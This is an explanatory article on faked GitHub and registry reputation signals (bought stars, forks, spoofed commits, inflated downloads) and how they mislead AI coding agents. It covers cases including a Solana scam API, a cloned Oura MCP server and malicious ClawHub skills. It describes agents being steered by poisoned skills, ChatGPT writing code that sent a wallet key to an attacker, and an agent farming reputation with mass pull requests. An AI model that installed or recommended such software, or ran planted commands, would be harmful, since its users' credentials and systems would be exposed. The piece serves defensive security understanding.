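# Faked reputation on GitHub and other code platforms, and how it deceives AI agents

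## What is reputation laundering on a code platform, and why does it work on AI agents?

Reputation laundering is the practice of making untrustworthy software look trustworthy by passing it through platforms and accounts that people rely on to judge software. On a code platform, the attacker gives a malicious program a respectable page, with hundreds of approving users, a familiar author, a long history and a tidy manual. Human developers have encountered such pages for years, and AI coding assistants now do too, because they select, install and configure software as part of ordinary development work (Shan, 2026, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*). The malicious program can therefore reach a computer without anyone having looked at its page.

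### What a visitor to GitHub sees

GitHub is the main website on which programmers publish and share code. Each project is kept in a repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a folder. It holds the project's files, its documentation and the history of every change. Each saved change is a commit, stored with a date, a unique identifier and an author's name. A fork is a copy of someone else's repository under one's own account. The contributor list shows whose commits went into the project. A release is a packaged version for users to download. The README is a text file that explains what the software does and how to install it. GitHub displays it automatically and tells repository owners that it is often the first thing a visitor reads.

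Any GitHub user can star a repository to bookmark it or to thank its maintainer. The number of stars appears at the top of the repository's page, and many of GitHub's rankings depend on it, according to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) surveyed 791 developers and found that three out of four considered the star count before using or contributing to a project. The star count is thus a trust signal, meaning any visible fact that people use to judge software. Other trust signals include an author's identity and a cryptographic signature.

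A star measures attention. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) tested how well attention tracks use. The study compared star and download counts for 925,978 packages in three programming languages using distance correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. The correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. About a quarter of the PHP packages had many downloads but few stars, probably because developers seldom think to star the small utilities that their programs depend on. The researchers also searched the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites for traces of 58 JavaScript libraries. Stars tracked use better in that test, with a correlation of 0.61 to the number of detected deployments.

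So stars carry some information about use, at least for libraries that run in a browser. They carry no direct information about safety, and a correlation across hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary projects gives little protection against the one project whose owner bought its stars. The social scientist Donald T. Campbell wrote in 1979 that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) opens with this principle, known as Campbell's law. The study counts a star as fake if someone bought it, traded it or gave it for a reward, because such a star reflects no real interest in the repository. People look for repositories by popularity, recent activity and keyword, and Cheng, Ma and colleagues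 (2026), in *Weaponizing the Commons*, found abusers manipulating all three.

### Agents, skills and registries

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as web search and a command line. The model itself only produces text, so it works through a harness, which Shan describes as a program that sends the model its task, executes the commands the model writes and returns the results. Some harnesses wait for a person to approve each command, while others run commands without approval.

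Users commonly extend their agents with skills or MCP servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts. According to Agent Skills, the project that publishes the format, an agent at first loads only the name and description of each skill, then reads and follows the full instructions when a task matches the description, running the bundled code if needed. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to a service or data source, such as a calendar or a company database, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Both are ordinary software that anyone can write and put on GitHub.

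People and agents find packages, skills and servers through registries, which are public catalogues. Older registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, store the packages themselves. Catalogues of MCP servers mostly store descriptions and links, and much of what they list is hosted on GitHub. Gooding (2025) reported in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* that scraping GitHub was a common way to discover servers before an official registry existed. When GitHub (2025) opened its own registry with a curated first selection, it said it already hosted most MCP servers.

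The official MCP Registry, launched in September 2025, supplies entries that marketplaces and sub-registries take in and adapt. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, its maintainers called these entries publishers' "self-reported information". Before publication, the registry checks only that the publisher owns the GitHub account or web domain tied to the server's name. Users can flag malicious entries, which the maintainers can then remove. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, malware scanning is left to the underlying package registries and the downstream marketplaces, and the marketplaces are expected to collect new entries about once an hour.

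### Manufacture, copying, acceptance

Reputation laundering has three steps. The attacker fakes a reputation signal, other sites copy it, and an AI agent accepts the copies as independent evidence.

Suppose a developer named Ines Moravec has spent three years writing an honest MCP server for a bookkeeping service named Tallywell. Her repository has 90 stars. An attacker opens an account whose name differs from hers by one letter and uploads her code with its commit history, so her name appears in the fake's contributor list. (A programmer whose own project was cloned describes this effect in an article for freeCodeCamp.) The attacker changes the README's installation section to point to a different download and buys 200 stars. The seller delivers them from Sybil accounts, which one party runs while pretending that each belongs to a separate person. A few of these accounts also fork the repository,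 and the fake now looks more popular than the original.

A catalogue that collects MCP servers from GitHub then picks up the new repository and gives it a page. Such pages commonly reprint details from the repository. Augment Code's *MCP Registry* page, for instance, shows a project's star count, number of forks and installation text. Someone compiling a list of tools for accountants finds Tallywell in the catalogue and adds it, and search engines index all of these pages. Only the attacker needs to have lied, but each copy leaves out information. On GitHub, a sceptic could have opened the list of the 200 accounts and seen that they were all a week old, but the catalogue shows only the number 200.

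Checking who owns a name would not have stopped this, because the attacker really does own the lookalike account. Proof of ownership shows who published an entry, but not whether that person deserves trust. A star count copied into a catalogue may also belong to different code. Koch and colleagues found a Ruby package with 1,953 downloads that named React's repository as its source. React is a JavaScript library with about 217,000 stars, and its repository contains no Ruby code. They could not explain the link, but a catalogue that used it to fetch stars would have credited the obscure package with React's stars, without anyone having to buy them.

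In the last step, a user asks an agent to connect Tallywell to the company's accounts. The agent searches the web and finds the repository, the catalogue page and the list. All three describe the same server as capable, and two mention its 200 stars. If the agent mistakes this for agreement among independent sources, it recommends or installs the fake.

Several favourable signs are stronger evidence than one only if they come from separate sources. Suppose honest projects display some sign three times as often as malicious ones. Seeing it should triple the odds that a project is honest, and seeing three independent signs like it should multiply the odds by 27. Three copies of the same sign still only triple the odds, because the copies add no information. If attackers buy the sign so readily that malicious projects display it as often as honest ones, it doesn't change the odds at all, however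 many pages repeat it. An agent that counts pages treats each repetition as independent evidence, so it becomes more confident that a project is honest when the odds haven't changed.

All of this has happened in practice. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the business browser maker Island, traces a malware campaign called FakeGit from copied projects, through public registries, to the recommendations of commercial AI assistants.

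### Why agents are exposed, and what they could do better than people

Most of what an agent learns about an unfamiliar repository comes from its owner, who supplies the README, the description and the release notes. The same is true for human visitors, but good prose used to give them a weak sign that a project was legitimate, because a proper manual took work to write. AI can now do that work. In March 2025 Trend Micro described attackers who used AI to generate convincing READMEs for fake repositories. Skills increase an agent's exposure, because the owner's text becomes the agent's working instructions once the agent has installed the skill.

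A small test in the study by He and colleagues suggests what can happen when a model has only the owner's text to judge a repository by. The researchers sorted repositories with fake stars into categories, including one for spam and phishing. As a check, they had a language model, o3-mini, do the same sorting from a task description, the category definitions and each README. The model agreed strongly with the human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But it missed some well-disguised phishing repositories because their READMEs looked legitimate. The human coder could open other files when necessary and the model could not, so the result reflects what the model was given as much as its judgement. Far stronger models have also replaced o3-mini since then.

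People may also notice warning signs outside the README, such as a profile with no history, a username that is slightly off, or a complaint from an earlier victim. One malicious repository in the same study had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, and a discussion thread on the site warned that it contained malware. An agent whose search tool returns only the README as plain text would see none of this unless it looked for it.

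An agent's speed makes a mistake more damaging, because it can go from search result to installed program in one run, with no pause for anyone to reconsider. It often works on a machine where its user is logged in to email, cloud services and code repositories, and malicious code that runs there can use the same access. Island therefore advises companies to try new skills and servers first in an isolated environment that holds no credentials.

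Agents are not inherently worse than people at judging a repository. A person browsing GitHub has no easy way to tell a fake star from a real one, and He and colleagues had to build a detection tool to do it. Few people read the source code of what they install, and fewer still open the list of accounts that starred it, although GitHub lets anyone view that list for a public repository. An agent with a command line can easily read every file, look up when the accounts were created, and compare a suspected copy with the original line by line. GitHub limits how fast programs may query its data, which would slow a check of many thousands of accounts but would barely affect a check of 200. In some of Island's trials, the assistant Claude Code inspected a malicious repository, recognised the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it. In another run, it had the same means of checking but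 passed on the attacker's installation steps.

### Prompt injection and compromised projects

Two other attacks reach agents by similar routes but call for different defences. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to the model in text it will read, such as a line in a web page telling it to forward private files. The attack succeeds if the model treats that text as instructions it should obey. Reputation laundering can deceive even an agent that obeys only its user, because the user asked for a good server and the agent misjudged which one was good. The fake Tallywell page contains an ordinary description and installation steps written for any reader, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing to remove. An attacker can also combine the two methods, using a laundered reputation to persuade a user to install a skill whose instructions then turn the agent against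 that user.

In the other attack, the attacker compromises an honest project by taking over a maintainer's account or slipping malicious code into software that people already use. Shan cites an attack on npm packages, reported by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in September 2025, that spread through maintainers' accounts and automation. The stars, history and named author of such a project are all real, so an agent that could spot every fake star would still install the malicious version. Evidence tying that particular version to its source code and the way it was built might help.

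The two can overlap. He and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a false reputation to become a maintainer of an important project and then compromise it from within. They found no evidence that anyone had used fake stars this way.

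## How are stars, forks, contributors, histories and READMEs faked?

A repository's GitHub page shows activity from other accounts, such as stars and forks. Faking that activity takes many accounts. The page also shows what the owner has uploaded, including the commits and the README, which can be faked with a single account because GitHub displays most of an owner's uploads without checking whether they are true.

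### Stars

A repository's star count is the number of accounts that have starred it, and every account counts equally. He and colleagues criticise this design because an account that a star seller registered last week adds as much as the account of a developer who uses the software every day. One account can also star any number of repositories, so a seller can spread the cost of each account over many customers.

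Repositories get fake stars in three ways, according to the same study. Merchants sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100, on their own websites, in messaging apps and on general shopping platforms. Developers trade them. Companies also give gifts to people who star a project. The makers of the database OceanBase did this, and their chief technology officer later apologised. *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar case from 2019, when the Korean phone company SK Telecom reportedly gave free drinks in return for stars. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

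Du and colleagues studied star exchanges, including a website where members posted their repositories and starred each other's, whatever the code was like. The site used GitHub's API to check whether members had returned the stars they received, and it publicly listed those who hadn't. The researchers also found more than 20 chat groups with the same purpose, the largest of which had over 1,020 members and charged $1.49 to join. In four groups they watched for more than a year, members posted about 20 repositories a day for promotion, and 20 to 30 members actively confirmed that they had done as asked. Many of these people were presumably ordinary developers with projects of their own, which would make their stars harder to recognise as fake than those from an empty account.

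In those groups a star cost $0.40. He and colleagues found merchants charging between $0.10 and about $2 in July 2024, with promised delivery times ranging from instant to a month. devtake's *Inside GitHub's fake star economy* gives a range of $0.03 to $0.85 for 2026. More expensive stars may last longer. Saxena describes a March 2023 test in which engineers at the software company Dagster bought stars from two sellers. A month later, all 100 of the stars that cost €0.85 each were still there, but a quarter of a batch of 1,000 bought for $64 had gone. The cheaper batch still cost less than nine cents per surviving star. At ten cents each, the 200 stars on the fake Tallywell page would have cost the attacker $20.

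The accounts that give fake stars can look respectable. Du and colleagues saw accounts on sale on the dark web for about $2 each. Most of the suspected promotion accounts they examined for 2018 were created between 2013 and 2016, and the researchers suspected that sellers had bought, rented or broken into them. About 78% had a custom profile picture, compared with 26% of 100,000 randomly chosen ordinary accounts. The promotion accounts also followed one another to seem reputable. On these figures, an agent that treated a profile picture and a few followers as signs of a real person would tend to prefer the fakes. According to devtake, accounts with a five-year history and some real repositories now sell for about $5,000 because they don't stand out in any sample of the accounts that starred a project.

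Cheaper stars are easier to detect. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought 50 stars for each of 25 Python projects in May 2023, and every one came from an account created around 20 April of that year. GitHub appears to have removed most of them later, since the median star count in this group fell from about 70 to 22. A seller with older accounts avoids this trace but still has to deliver on time, so the same accounts star the same customers' repositories within short periods. Detection tools look for this pattern, which is called lockstep. Some fake accounts also star famous projects as camouflage, so a few fake stars on a popular repository don't prove that its owner bought them.

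It is less certain that buying stars persuades anyone. Shen and colleagues chose their 25 projects at random from 622 newly listed Python packages, and asked acquaintances to star those projects and 75 others. The most heavily promoted group gained a median of 69 more stars than the untouched packages. Over the next five months, they found no detectable effect on downloads, forks or other activity. An observational study by He and colleagues did find a small effect. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month, a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. After two months the relationship turned negative.

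I would not take much comfort from either result.

Sixty-nine stars is a modest number, and an attacker may need to fool only one careless company, an effect far too small for such an experiment to detect. Shen and colleagues add that coding agents often install packages with little human oversight, so the scrutiny that may have protected developers in 2023 is largely missing when agents do the installing.

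### Forks

A repository's fork count is the number of copies other accounts have made of it with GitHub's fork function. Forking is free, takes one click, and doesn't commit anyone to working on the copy. In the chat groups that Du and colleagues joined, a fork cost $0.50, slightly more than a star. In 2018, suspected promotion accounts made an average of 8.9 forks, twice as many as normal accounts, and gave an average of 91.5 stars, more than four times as many. The researchers attributed the larger gap in stars to recruiters, who pay more attention to stars than to forks.

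Forks and stars often come from the same seller. He et al. sorted the accounts in star campaigns by their activity on GitHub and found a group, 7.5% of the total, whose activity was 52% starring and 44% forking. They believe these accounts belong to merchants who sell both. When a repository is promoted this way, its fork count adds no independent evidence to its star count. Anyone can check whether the same accounts starred and forked a repository, but an overlap is only suggestive, because a real user may do both.

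An attacker can copy a project without forking it by downloading the code and uploading it as a new repository. GitHub marks a fork with a link to the original, which would lead visitors to the genuine version, but the new repository has no such link.

### Contributors and dates

GitHub builds a project's contributor list from its commits, which developers make with git, a program that records changes to code on their own computers. Git copies the author's name and email address from the user's settings into each commit without checking them. GitHub then looks for an account with the same address. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that this match alone links a commit to a user, and that the link gives the user no access to the repository. A project's page may therefore show a contributor who has never heard of the project.

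*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how attackers can create commits under a well-known developer's name at no cost, using the email address visible in the histories of the developer's public projects. The victim isn't notified, and the false commit doesn't appear in the activity overview on either the victim's or the attacker's profile. In 2021, someone used the names of legitimate developers to push malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language.

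Copying a whole repository has the same effect with less effort, because the old commits keep their original authors. Sansec's *Magento Developers Impersonated in Targeted GitHub Malware Operation* (2026) shows the page of one such copy, where a real developer of software for Magento, an online-shop system, appears next to the malicious account.

Real authors can also be missing from the contributor list, sometimes for innocent reasons. GitHub's *Viewing a project's contributors* says the contributors graph shows only the top 100 people and leaves out anyone whose email address isn't connected to an account. The graph also ignores work that hasn't reached the project's main line of development, and can take about 24 hours to update after an owner rewrites the history. Attackers can also remove a name by uploading the files without the old commits. The real author was missing from a malicious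 copy of an MCP server for the Oura health ring. An agent can therefore conclude little from whether the expected name is on the list.

GitHub's remedy is to let developers sign commits with a private cryptographic key. It shows a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key registered to the developer's account. Users can also turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name as "Unverified". Few people use either feature. Sharma and Kancherla examined 60 leading repositories over five years, leaving out commits by bots and those made on GitHub's website, and found that only about 10% of commits were verified. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning. Because verified commits are so rare, a missing badge is little reason to distrust a project. A badge also shows only who signed a commit, not who controls the repository now. The signature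 is part of the commit, so someone who copies a signed history should get its badges too.

Dates are as easy to fake as names, because the person who makes a commit also sets its date. Du and colleagues paid a promotion service to improve a test account's record, and its contributions for 2016 rose from two to 190. The Magento copies were less than a day old when Sansec found them, but their commits appeared much older. Sansec calls those dates fabricated, though copying an existing history would also preserve its genuine old dates.

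The owner can't backdate the repository itself as easily, because GitHub records its creation date. If a repository created yesterday contains three years of commits, an agent has good reason to look for an older copy, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a move from another site. Dormant accounts that suddenly become active may be another hint. Those in the Magento case had been dormant for months.

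### Ten thousand copied projects

*How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes how widely attackers use this method. Orchid, a developer who publishes under that name, searched Bing for one of their own projects and found someone else's repository with the same name and description. It contained all the original commits and listed Orchid as a contributor. An hour earlier, its owner had added one more commit, which put a link to a ZIP archive in the README. Orchid then found a second copied project with the same addition.

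In both copies, an identical commit replaced the latest one every few hours. Orchid reported the copies to GitHub, which removed them about six weeks later.

Orchid looked for more of these repositories in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. Five days of data contained 16 million uploads of commits. The first search, for repositories that changed every few hours and met several other conditions, found only 14. Orchid checked these by hand and saw that all of them had last changed 20 hours earlier, so the search had been too narrow. A wider search, for repositories updated between one and 24 times a day, returned 40,000. About 10,000 of them fit the whole pattern of copied commits, a new repository that wasn't a fork, and a final README change with a link to an archive.

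Orchid states that all 10,000 archives contain a trojan, which is malware disguised as useful software. The search as described matches repositories by their pattern and doesn't scan the archives, so the total is accurate only if few honest projects behave this way. That seems a fair assumption, given how odd the behaviour is. Other investigators have found the scheme at a similar scale. Orchid later linked to an analysis of the FakeGit campaign as an account of the same operation, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that FakeGit involved 7,600 repositories from about 6,600 profiles. Removing one account therefore usually removes only one or two repositories.

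Orchid does not know why the attackers keep replacing the same commit, but guesses that it helps them avoid GitHub's automatic checks. They may have copied new and obscure projects because a copy can easily come first in search results when few other pages match the query. The freeCodeCamp article, written by someone whose own project was cloned, reports that GitHub's search results, when sorted by most recent update, also favored the clone, putting it at the top and the untouched original further down.

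The same author was puzzled that the clone had more than 2,000 registered commits, but only the first and last were visible. Orchid's observation likely explains this. If each new commit replaces the previous one, the activity record keeps growing while the visible history stays the same length. A program that measures how actively someone maintains a project could rate such a clone as exceptionally healthy.

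The copied code may be harmless. VPN Central's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* summarises an investigation by the security firm Hexastrike into 109 clones that kept most of the original source code. The attackers had replaced the projects' real guidance with download buttons that led to a malicious ZIP file stored among the source files. An agent that reviewed only the program code could approve such a repository and then follow its README to the malware. Checking only the download link may not help either. Orchid submitted the link to one of the archives to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners, and the scan found nothing. VirusTotal detected the trojan once it had the file.

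### READMEs

GitHub does not calculate any part of a README, and a language model can write one at almost no cost. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*, from March 2025, describes repositories that contained only a README. They advertised game cheats, cracked software and cryptocurrency tools. Every link led to a malicious file in the releases section, where visitors expect to find finished versions of a program. An earlier campaign, in October 2024, spread the same kind of malware through fake download pages outside GitHub and used GitHub only to store the files. The generated READMEs replaced those pages, so the whole deception took place on GitHub, a site that people trusted.

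Trend Micro recognised the machine-written text by its many emoji, unnatural phrasing, linked logo and highly structured layout. These signs are less reliable now, because honest developers also use AI for their documentation and newer models write more naturally. It is better to examine the links, because an attacker can polish the text but still has to get the reader to the malicious file. A README for a Python library that tells users to download a ZIP file containing a Windows program is suspicious, however well it is written.

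A clean README can also change later. Hao He and colleagues found a repository that looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. It had 197 apparently fake stars, and 175 were still there a year later. A catalogue that copied the repository's description during those six months might still show the harmless version.

### Borrowed links

Instead of buying stars, an attacker can display another project's, a trick called starjacking. A package in a registry such as npm or PyPI usually names the GitHub repository that holds its source code, and some registries display that repository's statistics next to the package. Checkmarx, a software security company, showed in 2022 that npm, PyPI and Yarn, another JavaScript registry, did not check whether the package and the repository were related. A malicious package could therefore name a famous project's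 repository and appear with its stars. Starjacking costs nothing, and it doesn't change the famous project's own page, so the owner has little reason to notice.

Registries have since closed much of this gap. Checkmarx's *Falling Stars* examined 21 registries and found that most show no GitHub statistics. Yarn removed them. Since August 2024, PyPI has shown them only for packages uploaded through its trusted publishing system, in which an automated process in the GitHub repository uploads the package and proves to PyPI where it came from. At the time of the study, npm still displayed unverified counts of issues (problem reports) and pull requests (proposed changes), and CPAN, the Perl registry, also displayed unverified GitHub statistics.

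Some registries, such as Go's package site, avoid the problem by taking both the code and the statistics directly from GitHub. Their figures belong to the right project but still include any bought stars. Checkmarx counts Ruby's registry in this group, but that seems inconsistent with the obscure Ruby package that named React's repository as its source.

Starjacking leaves a mismatch between a package and the repository it links to. The repository doesn't contain the package's code, or its documentation points to a package with a different name. An agent can check both in a minute if it opens the repository instead of relying on the star count shown beside the package.

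### Contributions and downloads

Developers also judge an account by its work on other people's projects. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024), a June post to the Open Source Security Foundation's mailing list, passed on a warning from maintainers that accounts were commenting on already closed issues and approving already closed pull requests. These comments and approvals change nothing in the project, but they make an account look active. The tactic can be spotted because the approval comes after the decision on the pull request.

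AI agents can now also build a reputation by making real contributions. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports on "Kai Gritun", an agent whose GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks, the agent opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and several important projects accepted its changes. It also copied well-known repositories in bulk and emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. According to a news report on longform.social, the security company Socket called this reputation farming but said the contributions were harmless and had passed human review.

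The code in that case worked, and Socket acknowledged that open-source software had gained some improvements, so nothing was fake in the way a bought star is. But an attacker used to need months of a person's time to build a record of useful small fixes. A study by He and colleagues found that accounts in star campaigns rarely opened issues or pull requests, which are much harder to fake than stars. Their data end in 2024, and that difference in difficulty is smaller now that an agent can produce a hundred pull requests in two weeks.

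Faking downloads requires no accounts. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,823 Python packages 100 times. PyPI's official statistics included these downloads, and the researchers' filter for known bots did not remove them. The median count rose from about 20 to about 100, for little more than the cost of the internet traffic. No extra human downloads followed over the next four months. The daily figures showed a sudden jump that ended when the script stopped, but a visitor who sees only the total can't tell that from steady use. ClawHub, a registry of skills for agents, has also had trouble with inflated download counts.

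Malware can also build up a high download count without anyone setting out to fake it. The Hacker News reports more than 14 million recorded downloads from about 200 FakeGit repositories, an average of about 70,000 each. It is unclear how many came from people, automated scanners or the attackers' own programs. An agent that ranked software by downloads would favour these repositories either way.

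## How have faked projects reached AI agents in practice?

Researchers have documented four main cases in which attackers used faked projects against people who work with AI assistants. The first cost a trader about $2,500 in November 2024, and the latest, FakeGit, became public in July 2026. Investigators usually start from the malicious repository, so they know much more about the fake signals than about the people who were deceived. Only some of the reports describe what an AI agent did.

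### The fake Solana interface

In November 2024 a trader used ChatGPT to write a script for buying a cryptocurrency token on Pump.fun, a popular trading site built on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) retraces the conversation, which the trader later published in full. ChatGPT's first two scripts were harmless but too general. After the trader specified Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that called SolanaApis, supposedly an API (a service that other programs can use over the internet) for trading on Solana. The code sent SolanaApis the private key to the trader's wallet, which gives whoever has it control of the wallet. The script had syntax errors, and the trader needed several more rounds with ChatGPT to get it to run. Within 30 minutes of the first successful run, a thief had emptied the wallet.

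The trader had been careless. heise online, in *ChatGPT*, notes that the trader used a main wallet instead of a test account, and that the code plainly showed where the private key went. But it is easy to see why the search for an API led to SolanaApis. Pump.fun offered no official API for buying tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that the SolanaApis documentation described this task in nearly the same words as the trader's request. Legitimate services existed, but they took more programming because they let users sign each transaction on their own computers and never asked for the key. Many people wanted an API for this task, and the attacker's documentation had little competition.

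Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how the attacker made SolanaApis look established by promoting it through blog tutorials, forum questions with answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake GitHub accounts shared a trading program called Moonshot-Volume-Bot, which contained the malicious API. These accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures, social media pages and a believable coding history. Chen and colleagues add that the attacker also placed documentation on Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, which developers consult every day. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) passed on Netcraft's warning on 3 July 2025.

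Netcraft believes that the attacker designed the accounts to end up in the training data of AI models. In the trader's case, ChatGPT probably found the attacker's domain by searching the web, although Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to contaminated training data. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, which suggests a web search. The dates also point away from training data. The founder of the security firm SlowMist says the attacker registered the domain only two months before the theft. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, was trained on data up to October 2023. The domain didn't exist until about a year after that, so the model could hardly have memorised it.

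The route matters to defenders because a search engine can drop a malicious page as soon as someone reports it, while a model keeps what it learned in training. GitHub quickly removed the repository that the trader reported, but in August 2025 Chen and colleagues found the service itself still running at a slightly different address.

Netcraft also concludes that the campaign reached developers through AI coding assistants. It found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI tools such as Cursor. That is good evidence that developers used the code, but they could have found it in a tutorial and pasted it in themselves. Netcraft did not ask any assistant for Solana code. It instead asked GPT-4.1 for the login pages of 50 well-known brands, and about a third of the domains the model gave did not belong to the brand.

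Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the training route. They collected pages from lists of known scams and had language models write coding requests to match each page. They gave more than 265,000 of these requests to four models that had no access to the web. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services flagged as malicious. Ordinary developers would see a lower rate, since every request was based on a scam page. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 already contained a known scam address, so the models were partly repeating what they had been given.

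Models also write code with malicious addresses when the prompt names no scam site. The researchers built a benchmark from prompts that had led all four models to write such code. On the 1,035 of these prompts that named no scam site, seven newer models, all released in 2025, did so between 14% and 49% of the time. When GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to check every address, its rate on the benchmark fell from 50% to 29%. So a model can recommend a fake service from memory, though ChatGPT probably didn't do so in the Pump.fun case.

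### The Oura server

Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces how a malicious copy of an MCP server got into a registry. Tomek Korbak, then an engineer at OpenAI, had written the original server, which lets a language model read the sleep and recovery data from a user's Oura ring.

About three months before Straiker's February 2026 report, one GitHub account created a clean copy of the server, and four other accounts forked it. About a month later, a new account published another copy. Its source code matched the original, but the release archive held an extra file containing a disguised script. The script installed SmartLoader, a program that fetches further malware, and SmartLoader installed StealC, which steals browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to access other systems. The malware also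 created scheduled tasks, named to look like audio drivers, so that it would run again after a restart.

The malicious copy then appeared alongside legitimate entries on MCP Market, a catalogue of MCP servers. A developer who looked it up would have found working code, full documentation and a list of several contributors that didn't include Korbak.

Straiker treats all five earlier accounts as fakes run by one operator, who supposedly spent months building credibility. As evidence, it cites that the accounts were created recently, showed similar activity, made commits around the same time, and forked one another's projects. It calls Korbak's absence from the contributor list a "smoking gun". Straiker and Island, the company that investigated FakeGit, both sell security products, and Straiker advertises a tool that detects networks of fake contributors.

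At least one of the five accounts probably belongs to a real developer. Someone using the name punkpeye maintains awesome-mcp-servers, a widely used list of MCP servers, and writes on the blog of Glama, a registry for such servers. GitHub usernames are unique, so this person's account appears to be the one that Straiker lists as fake. Maintaining a list of MCP servers also gives this person an obvious reason to fork one.

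This casts doubt on more than one of the five profiles that Straiker called fake. If forking the clean copy doesn't show that punkpeye is fake, it doesn't show that the other three accounts that forked it are either. Even the person who made the clean copy may simply have wanted to adapt Korbak's server. The attacker could then have copied that project along with its history, and the contributor list would have come with it, as it did in the copies of Orchid's project. This would explain Korbak's absence from the list only if the clean copy had already lost his commits, but it doesn't require the attacker to have built up a network of fake people over time. Straiker's tentative link to China is also doubtful, because it rests partly on the account behind the clean copy.

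The malware, the new account that published it and the registry listing don't depend on any of this. But Straiker names no victims and doesn't describe any agent that recommended or installed the server. The thousands of developers it calls exposed are people who could have come across the listing.

### ClawHub

OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that runs on its user's computer and can read email, change files and execute commands. It became popular within days in January 2026, first as Clawdbot and then as Moltbot. Users add abilities by installing skills from a public registry, ClawHub, which shows how many times each skill has been downloaded.

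The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested whether download counts on ClawHub were reliable. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to its count, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. ClawHub didn't limit requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person, as he explained in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he stopped the experiment. Its backdoor only showed them a message saying they had been hacked.

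In this demonstration, a person chose the skill before the agent was involved. According to Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned Clawdbot Skill*, a user asked Claude Code what Elon would do, and Claude Code opened the skill and read all of its files, including one with O'Reilly's concealed instructions. It then asked the user for permission to run a command that used a web address O'Reilly had registered because it resembled the registry's own. The user agreed, and Claude Code ran the command. The user had installed the skill because of its false download count and approved the command because of the lookalike address.

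Silverfort, an identity security company, let an agent choose a skill. By March 2026 ClawHub had begun to limit repeat downloads, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes an unprotected function that still let anyone raise a skill's download count directly. The researchers published a skill for Outlook email and calendars that also sent them the username and network domain of whoever ran it. They sent more than 20,000 requests to raise its download count, and within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities. The number of people who used it was probably smaller than the number of runs, because one agent may use an email skill many times a week.

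When Silverfort's researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to pick a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited the skill's high score. ClawHub calculates this score partly from how well a skill's text matches the request and partly from its downloads, so the fake downloads had raised it. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to showing that a fake signal changed an agent's decision. But it is only one choice, and the researchers don't report what the agent picked before they inflated the downloads. The agent might have picked the skill for its description anyway. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

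Real attackers had been on ClawHub since January. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the registry, which found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy counted at least 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history, including ones that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* attributes them to 12 publisher accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067, or 90%.

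These totals exclude skills that are careless with passwords or commands but not malicious. VirusTotal (2026) stresses that distinction, and its main example of deliberate malice is the most active ClawHavoc publisher. One attacker could run several of the twelve accounts, and PolySwarm suggests that some may originally have belonged to other people.

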